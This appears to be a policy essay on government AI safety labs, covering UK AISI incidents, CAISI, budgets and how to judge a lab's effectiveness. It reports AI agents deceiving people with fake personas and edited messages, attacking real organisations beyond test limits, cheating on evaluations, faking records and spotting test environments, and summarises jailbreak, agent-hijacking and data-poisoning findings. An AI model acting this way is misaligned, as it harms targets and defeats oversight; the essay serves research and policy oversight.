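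That agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It created several fake people to press the maintainer to approve the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused. Scientific American reports that UK AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained and possibly deceptive behaviour against a real person without being told to. The lab found no resulting harm, but it admitted that the outcome had depended on an alert human rather than a technical barrier.

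The agents behaved this way from 25 to 28 July. The lab contained them within about an hour of noticing, but nobody was watching the tests, and it noticed only because its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. OpenAI says the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several they could not, but did not explain what the agents could do on the internet. Some runs also had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible without breaking the rules. The faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation, because agents also broke the rules in runs where the task was solvable.

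UK AISI had good reason to expect trouble. On 21 July it had published a post reporting that models cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was already public. In April, an agent that UK AISI had put in an isolated test environment had worked out which organisation was running it. UK AISI later conceded that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with older models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

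The lab then changed how it runs these tests:

- Staff must justify giving an agent internet access, which used to be the default in its cyber ranges.
- New monitoring should flag or block forbidden actions during a test.
- Researchers check that each task is possible by the intended route.
- The lab is searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour that it missed.

The Zero Energy tests ran with the internet off, so the most important change seems to still be in place. The network error in that range suggests that set-up checks are still weak. UK AISI also used the accident to design the supply-chain test of Astra, which simulated a similar temptation.

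UK AISI had published a technical report on the accident by 5 August, about a week after discovering it. OpenAI took much longer to warn Australia about Medicare. Before publishing, AISI also warned GitHub, the software platform the agents had used, and it said it would arrange an outside review by METR. Out-Law reports that some commentators had suspected developers of using such incidents to advertise how powerful their models were. A public lab has no model to advertise, though it does have an interest in protecting its budget.

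It has been less open with Parliament. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in a letter of 7 September that its July request to meet the lab had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

### Alignment grants, mathematical guarantees and free tools

Testing doesn't fix the problems it finds, so Britain also pays for research on making models safe through the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers run by UK AISI. In February 2026 it announced grants to 60 projects and said that total funding had reached £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project if the fund spends it all on them. Companies and foreign institutes have contributed, including OpenAI, which gave $7.5 million. Sharing the cost helps because every company would rather let its rivals pay for safety research, but OpenAI's contribution also gives it some influence over a fund that should produce independent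 work. It's too early to judge the projects by their results.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a more unusual programme called Safeguarded AI, which started with £59 million. Under the original plan, researchers would write a mathematical model of some part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and a precise statement of what must not happen, such as the grid losing power for more than a certain time. An AI system would then have to prove that its actions would keep the risk below an agreed limit, and a simpler program would check the proof before allowing the actions.

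This approach is attractive because checking a proof is much easier than understanding a neural network. But the proof applies only to the mathematical model, so if the model of the grid leaves out a type of storm, the proof offers no protection against it. Writing a precise statement of what a general chatbot must not do to its users would be harder still.

In late 2025, ARIA dropped its plan to give about £18 million to a new organisation that would develop the machine-learning part of the programme, because general models were improving quickly enough to do much of that work. It put more effort into the mathematical tools instead. That was probably sensible, but it means the programme now depends on companies' models to produce the proofs.

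Some of UK AISI's research has changed what experts believe. With Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, it studied data poisoning, in which someone plants text on the internet so that a future model learns a hidden flaw. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain share of the training data, which would be nearly impossible for a large model. The study found that about 250 documents were enough for models of very different sizes. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and the planted flaw only made the models produce nonsense, so nobody yet knows whether the result applies to frontier models or more harmful flaws.

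UK AISI's most widely used product may be Inspect, free software for running evaluations. It gives a model tasks, records what the model does and scores the result, so each group doesn't have to write its own programs to do this. METR switched to Inspect to measure how long a task AI can complete, and its measurements are among the most quoted figures in the field. UK AISI has since released tools for reading agents' transcripts and for stopping a test when more runs would add little. Such tools cost a government little to share and are useful even to people who distrust the lab's own findings.

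### CAISI

The US AI Safety Institute began in November 2023 as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major models before and after release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and made it the industry's main contact in the federal government for voluntary testing. He also asked it to guard against foreign regulation that he considered burdensome to American companies.

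*UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, puts the budget of the US body, CAISI, at about $10 million a year. The think tank IFP counts about $15 million for fiscal year 2026, because CAISI also received a $10 million loan spread over two years. IFP estimates that even a limited version of the centre would need $26 million a year to do the tasks the government has given it.

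CAISI has done useful work with this money. In January 2025, still under its old name, it studied agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions in an email or web page make an AI agent act against its user. The best attack in an existing test worked 11% of the time against an Anthropic model, while attacks that the institute's experts developed for that model worked 81% of the time. A company using only the existing test would have thought its agent far safer than it was.

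CAISI also compared Chinese models with American ones. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. The administration was keen to show that American AI was better, which gave readers some reason for suspicion, but DeepSeek publishes its weights, so anyone can repeat the test. In July 2026 CAISI and UK AISI jointly found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, was behind the leading American models at hacking.

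CAISI played a smaller part in the main events of 2026 than its purpose would suggest. *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (Almeida, 2026) reports that CAISI launched an initiative in February to develop standards for AI agents. But in June Trump put the NSA in charge of testing before release, and it is unclear how much CAISI's staff contributed to that month's export order. The centre stopped publishing its research after it lost two directors and changed its name again.

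### Institutes in other countries

About ten other countries have set up similar institutes, often with British help. Many of their published results come from joint work. In 2025 Singapore led an exercise with Japan, Canada, Britain and others that tested AI agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, partly in languages other than English. That is a sensible use of a small institute, because American companies test their models most thoroughly in English. Japan's institute has mainly published guides to testing, and Canada's has helped fund the Alignment Project.

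The EU's AI Office has legal powers that UK AISI lacks but has published much less technical research. Its main achievement so far is a code of practice from July 2025, which sets out how developers can meet their legal duties to assess and reduce serious risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. The code could affect more models than any single test, because signing gives a company a simpler way to show it is obeying the law.

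China's state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk assessment of Chinese and foreign models in July 2025. It covered seven areas, including hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, and sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones. No model reached the red zone, but most reached the yellow zone for persuasion. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the assessment is still good evidence that Chinese state researchers worry about many of the same dangers as British ones. Foreign experts can also examine its methods.

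### Cases in which a finding changed something

The clearest effect of these labs is that companies have fixed flaws the labs found. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer on the user's behalf. Combined with another weakness, the flaws could have let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of CAISI's report. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports about weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. It also found a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to redesign part of its defences.

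These accounts come largely from the companies, which like to show that they cooperate with governments. But the companies had to admit to serious flaws to give these accounts, which makes them more believable. The companies might have found the flaws themselves later, but an attacker might also have found them.

Findings have also changed the British government's advice. UK AISI tested Mythos Preview in April 2026. On 15 April, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned business leaders in *AI cyber threats* that new models could do hacking work that used to require rare expertise. After Zero Energy, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. Its recommendations, listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, include fixing known flaws within hours instead of days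 and disconnecting old systems that nobody can update. The agency admitted that only the urgency of this advice was new. It is unknown whether companies acted on it.

The largest political effect came from a letter UK AISI sent to Burnham on 29 November. The lab wrote that safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would work for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It also believed, though it stressed its uncertainty, that AI could improve faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and had it published. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. UK AISI is to draft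 standards for the agreement, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

It is hard to say how much of this the lab caused. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes journalist Tom Ough, who credits both the letter and an AI-assisted cyberattack that had shut down some of Britain's welfare services the week before. The attack probably made ministers willing to listen. But they also needed an explanation of what might come next from someone they trusted, and Burnham could get one within days because the lab already existed.

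### Cases in which a finding changed little

No government lab's test is publicly known to have stopped a release. In 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* points out that publicly known jailbreaks defeated the model's safeguards in most cases, and that with the right software it sometimes did better than experts at interpreting DNA. Anthropic had released the model about four weeks before the results came out and kept selling it, and the institutes did not object. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) wrote in their joint report on OpenAI's o1 that December that readers should not take the results as a judgement on whether a model was safe to release.

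That caution was reasonable when models were less capable and the tests were new, but it also meant that a company could never fail. In 2026, when test results had become much more alarming, developers still decided what to do. Anthropic had already limited Mythos Preview to selected partners when UK AISI published the evaluation that confirmed the danger. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6.2 Astra on 3 September, and the supply-chain result came out on 28 September. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that Astra had been on sale for two weeks when the public learned about Zero Energy. OpenAI replied that UK AISI had tested an earlier version and that the public one had stricter safeguards.

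These dates don't prove that companies ignored the lab, which usually shares its findings privately before release. OpenAI might have strengthened Astra's safeguards because of what it heard. On 30 November, two days after Burnham called him about the risks, Amodei said Anthropic would delay the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to make it safer. Anthropic could have planned the delay before the call. As long as the warnings are private and the decisions voluntary, outsiders can't tell whether the lab has a lot of influence or almost none.

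British law has not changed much either. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* records a minister telling the House of Lords in January 2026 that existing regulators would be "informed by the AISI findings", which placed no obligation on anyone. In October the AI minister, Narayan, promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) to "legislate wherever necessary". Australia has gone further. Its government announced an AI regulator in November, two months after OpenAI told it about the Medicare breach. Infostart's *Megalakul az AI-hatóság, de kell a „társadalom támogatása” is az úttörő országban* (2026) reports that the planned rules should include a duty to report AI risks and independent evaluation of the most advanced models. A single real breach seems to have moved Australian ministers further towards compulsory testing than three years of test results had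 moved British ministers.

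## How to set up a government safety lab and tell whether it works

UK AISI and CAISI both employ skilled testers, but neither can require a developer to provide a model, and their governments can change what they do without passing a law. A government starting a new lab can avoid some of these problems by deciding a few things before the lab has findings that people might want to hide.

### Mandate

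A safety lab can test models, research alignment, write standards and advise ministers in an emergency. If money is short, it should probably start with testing and emergency advice, which depend most on access to confidential information and on responding quickly. Outside researchers can do much of the alignment work with grants. The lab still needs a few alignment researchers of its own, because people who have tried to make a deceptive model honest can better judge a company's claim to have done it. Standards should come last, since a standard based on a weak test would encourage companies to train their models to pass that test.

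A lab's emergency advice is useful only if decision-makers use it. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the export order of June 2026 took it offline, but the results had little influence, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders fought over the decision. A law could require ministers to get a written assessment from the lab before using an emergency power. Ministers could still ignore the assessment, but auditors could later compare it with the decision.

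The lab should also practise for emergencies. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence warnings to the president. In its first year, it cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour. At an AI lab, testing would be the slow part, so a useful drill would be to give staff an unfamiliar jailbreak on a Friday evening and ask them to assess it by Sunday.

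A government safety lab should not also have the job of promoting the AI industry. Officials who have to attract investment will find it awkward to announce that an investor's model is dangerous. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose main mission is economic growth. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, the Pentagon or the State Department. A possible sign of this conflict is that a lab publishes bad results after an investment deal instead of before it.

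Enforcement should probably be separate as well. In November 2026 a House of Commons committee proposed that ministers decide how much risk to accept, UK AISI provide the evidence, and a new regulator enforce the rules, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Engineers will talk more openly to researchers who can't fine their employer. But the gain is limited, because the engineers would know that the regulator needs the lab's findings.

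### Legal place

A unit inside a ministry is the quickest to start, and being part of the government helps it get access. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) suggests that companies had a reason to cooperate with the first institutes because refusing could have led to tougher enforcement. But ministers can easily redirect such a unit. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), UK AISI's mandate changed twice in 15 months.

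A statute would make this harder. eWeek reported that Britain's Labour government once planned a bill to turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but don't run from day to day. The institute is still inside a ministry. In the United States, the AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's duties into law and require a study of moving it out of NIST, its parent agency. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

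A contractor-run lab could pay more and hire faster. However, the contractor might want work from the AI companies it tests, so the contract would have to forbid such work. A legislature might hesitate to let a contractor's employees demand a company's secrets. For a lab of a few hundred people, the best plan is probably to start inside a ministry and have the legislature pass a statute within two years that includes separate pay rules. This would provide most of what a contractor offers.

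The statute should protect the lab's director and its funding. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes an independent body to judge AI companies' answers about who controls them. Its test of independence, based on who can remove a member and who pays them, works for a lab too. A lab's director could have a fixed five-year term, and a minister who dismissed the director early would have to give the legislature a reason. The paper also proposes committing two years of funding before the body publishes its first judgement. UK AISI has had something similar. In 2025 the government gave it £240 million, more than three times its annual budget, according to Mint's *AI oversight*.

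The same proposal would dissolve the body after two years if no AI company or investment fund had taken part. A government lab shouldn't copy this rule, because companies could then close the lab by refusing to work with it.

### Access

The lab can ask for more than a chance to try the finished product.

| What the lab gets | What it could find | What it could miss | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
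| The finished model, over a remote connection | Weak safeguards | Harm before release | The findings come too late |
| An unreleased model with its safeguards off | Dangerous abilities, while the company can still act | How the company uses the model internally | The lab's own test causes harm |
| The weights | Some hidden flaws, by studying the network itself | Flaws that nobody yet knows how to detect | Spies steal them from the lab |
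| Logs of internal use | Agents breaking rules, or staff misusing a model | Anything the agents falsified or the company didn't record | The lab sees private information |

A lab should normally get the unreleased model with its safeguards off. When it needs the weights, its staff can study them on the company's computers, so there is no second copy for spies to steal. Logs matter because the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never meant for release. The lab could check a random sample and get the full logs after a serious incident. The lab should also get network records that agents can't edit, since the agents in the Hugging Face attack practised faking their own records.

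Voluntary access can begin immediately, but a company can end it at any time. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that no British rule requires anyone to tell Parliament when a company refuses. A cheap improvement would be a public register listing each leading model, whether the lab received it, and how many days before release. Companies could still refuse access, but journalists and customers would know which ones had.

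*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of a legal power to obtain models. The government has started to address that gap. In October it proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026).

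Using that power against an American company could be difficult. The company might keep its model out of Britain, or a US export order might forbid it to hand the model over. UK AISI began testing the newest models in October after working with the developers and the US government, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). A country that hosts no leading AI company therefore needs an agreement with Washington as well as a law. If it has neither, its lab may end up testing models the companies have already replaced.

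### Staff

CAISI struggles to recruit testers who could earn more at a company. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wants to attract them for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Short stays bring in recent experience, but staff spend a larger share of them learning the job. If new staff need six months to become useful, that is a quarter of a two-year stay but an eighth of a four-year one. A lab should therefore offer its senior testers permanent jobs and use secondments for specialists.

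Hiring people from AI companies, and losing staff to them, creates conflicts of interest, but a ban on such moves would exclude many of the best candidates. Collin Burns, the CAISI director whom the White House removed after four days, was a respected former Anthropic researcher. It would be better to require new staff to sell their shares in AI companies and stay out of tests of their former employer's models for a year.

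Staff moving to an AI company could first take six months of paid leave, so that they don't arrive with fresh knowledge of a rival's unreleased model. If 20 people did this each year and each cost the lab £182,000 a year, the leave would cost £1.8 million annually. Without such rules, staff may test a company's models less strictly shortly before they join it.

### Compute and a budget for 300 people

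The example below is for a British lab. Apart from the price of a test run, all the prices are assumptions.

- The lab employs 200 technical staff at an average of £130,000 and 100 other staff at £65,000. Pensions and payroll taxes add 40%.
- Ordinary offices cost £10,000 per person. A classified wing, with guards and separate computers, costs another £4 million a year.
- The lab spends £5 million on using companies' models. At $1.30 to the pound, this would buy about 15,000 test runs at $429 each, the median cost of a GPT-6 Astra run on UK AISI's hardest cyber range.
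- Outside experts, travel and software cost £7 million.
- Renting a chip as powerful as an H100 costs £2 an hour, or £17,520 a year.

| Yearly cost | 500 chips | 2,500 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | £45.5 million | £45.5 million | £45.5 million |
| Premises and security | £7 million | £7 million | £7 million |
| Companies' models | £5 million | £5 million | £5 million |
| Experts, travel and software | £7 million | £7 million | £7 million |
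| Rented chips | £8.8 million | £43.8 million | £175.2 million |
| Total | £73.3 million | £108.3 million | £239.7 million |
| Chips' share of the total | 12% | 40% | 73% |

Staff are the largest cost until the lab rents about 2,600 chips, or about 1,300 if the rental price doubled. Even the most expensive version of the lab costs a few per cent of the low estimate of the cost of matching Anthropic.

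The lab should train some models of its own so that researchers can hide a flaw in a small model and see whether auditors find it. This doesn't take many chips. A model with 13 billion parameters, the size of the largest in UK AISI's data-poisoning study, needs about 2 × 10^22 operations to train on 20 tokens per parameter. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and training uses 40% of that, 500 chips would take about 28 hours.

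The 10,000-chip lab could do a training run of 10^26 operations, about the size of the largest in 2025, in less than ten months. If it did, it would be hard to call it only a safety lab. The legislature could limit its training runs to 10^24 operations, which 2,500 chips could do in about 12 days. Without a limit, staff may gradually start building models because the models are impressive.

In its October budget, the British government announced an extra £120 million for UK AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Some of this money might do more good if spent on salaries instead of chips, because a lab with too few experienced people may get its results wrong, while a shortage of chips delays them. In the example, raising technical salaries by half would cost £18.2 million a year, about the same as renting 1,000 chips.

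A safety lab should also pay for the models it uses rather than accept free credits, like those OpenAI and Anthropic are giving Britain's biosecurity lab, because a company might withdraw them after an unfavorable report. Paying for the models would take only about 7% of the smallest budget discussed here.

### Publication

A lab needs a classified wing for tests that involve, for example, weapons secrets. The rest of its work should be open by default. Some staff should do both classified and open work, so that the open researchers don't spend months on a problem the classified researchers have already solved.

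The lab's director, not a minister, should decide what the lab publishes. A small security panel could remove dangerous details, but it would have to object within 30 days. The company could correct errors and ask the lab to protect trade secrets, but it couldn't change the conclusion. For each report that stayed secret, the lab would publish the model's name, the date and the general subject of the test.

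Such a list would make it easy to notice when a lab doesn't publish its results. The Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June, and Congress started asking why in August, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). ABC News compares CAISI's work with government crash tests, whose results are public. Unlike a crash-test report, though, details of a successful jailbreak would help criminals. That risk doesn't justify hiding how the lab works. CAISI had revealed little about its methods even while it was publishing results, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

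### Containing the lab's own tests

A lab that tests hacking can't assume its networks are sealed. Anthropic searched 141,006 of its hacking tests in July and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and broken into real organisations. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Irregular, a private testing firm, had supplied the network and set it up wrongly. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access. Two of the three models carried on after seeing signs that their targets were real.

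That is about one incident in 47,000 runs, a far lower rate than in UK AISI's accident that month. But UK AISI had left the internet open on purpose, so the difference says more about the set-up than about the models. It also hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because such an instruction had not seemed necessary. AISI now advises that containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing to behave. A new lab could copy the limits on internet access and the live monitoring that UK AISI introduced after the accident. Someone outside the test team should approve any internet access, and any restart after a forbidden action. The lab could also add these rules:

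- Agents get software from a local store that they can read but not change, so that they can't use it to leave each other messages.
- Before each run, a program inside the test network tries to reach the outside world.
- The lab warns anyone its agents have attacked within 24 hours, even if it doesn't yet know the full story.

These rules make tests less realistic, since real attackers use the internet. A simulated internet can help, but models may notice that it is fake. After the accident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues studied this problem in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). In simulations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 often decided that its targets weren't real, and gave bad reasons. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important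 evidence even when a model seems to think it is in a simulation.

If the containment is poor, an outsider may discover the problem before the lab does.

### Measures that are hard to fake

Counts of a lab's reports, tests and meetings are easy to collect, but they don't show whether the lab made anyone safer. The measures below are better, though people could still manipulate them.

| Measure | How to fake it | How to make that harder |
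|---|---|---|
| Findings that changed a release | Count trivial flaws, or changes the company had already planned | Give an auditor a sealed copy of each finding before the company decides |
| Results that others reproduced | Ask a friendly partner to repeat an easy test | Let an outside body choose which results to repeat |
| Days from access to report | Publish quickly but test badly | Also check how many results later prove wrong |
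| Share of senior testers who stay three years | Keep people who should leave | Publish where the others went |
| Correct warnings | Warn about everything | Give a probability and a deadline for each warning |

Companies already publish some evidence on the first measure. OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found, according to Transformer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with finding dozens of weaknesses before release. But these counts are limited evidence, because companies choose which findings to mention and a serious flaw can matter more than many small ones.

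The investigation of UK AISI's accident is a good example of one organisation reproducing another's result. Anthropic replayed the run from a point before the attack, and Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 attacked in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. UK AISI found similar behaviour in its own simulations. The agreement is fairly convincing because Anthropic had no obvious reason to exaggerate its model's faults, although the two organisations weren't fully independent.

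The lab's speed should be measured from the day it gets a model, but the release date matters too. The lab should record when it reported privately to the company and when it told the public, because the private report may arrive before the release even if the public one doesn't.

The Brier score, which weather forecasters use, can measure how accurate a lab's warnings are. It is the average squared difference between the probability the lab gave each event and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. A lab that exaggerates every danger would score badly. If it gives ten events a 90% chance each and three happen, its score is (3 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.57. It would have scored 0.25 by giving every event a 50% chance, and 0.21 by giving every event a 30% chance.

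A safety lab's forecasts should be about what models will be able to do, not about disasters, because a good warning may prevent the disaster and then look wrong. UK AISI's forecast about its hardest cyber range was of the right kind, though it was mistaken. *Who Can Say No?* proposes an independent body that would publish a yearly statement of its mistakes, and a safety lab should do the same.

### Signs that a lab is failing

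If a company stops sharing models soon after the lab criticises it, other companies may conclude that they can punish the lab too. The company might have another reason, such as new export rules, so the lab should ask why and publish the answer. The lab may also start softening its reports to keep access, which would be harder to see.

A long series of favourable reports is suspicious when models clearly have problems. If one model in five had a serious flaw that the lab could find, the chance of 15 favourable reports in a row would be 0.8^15, or about 3.5%. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, warned in 2025 that superficial testing could give models a "clean chit" too early. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, it asked for testing to be insulated from partnerships with industry.

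A safety test that every model passes can't show which models are safer, even if all of them are safe. A lab that still announces the passes as good news is probably trying to please someone. The lab should replace the test and keep the old version only to check that new models haven't become worse.

Replacing a director over the lab's findings would be the clearest sign of failure, but outsiders rarely know why a director left. Burns reportedly lost his job because he had worked at Anthropic, not because of anything CAISI had found, and NDTV reports that the administration gave no reason for the resignation of his successor, Chris Fall. In May the Commerce Department had also removed details of CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website. Any one of these events could be innocent, but when they happen within a few months and the lab also stops publishing, the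 legislature should question the former directors under oath.
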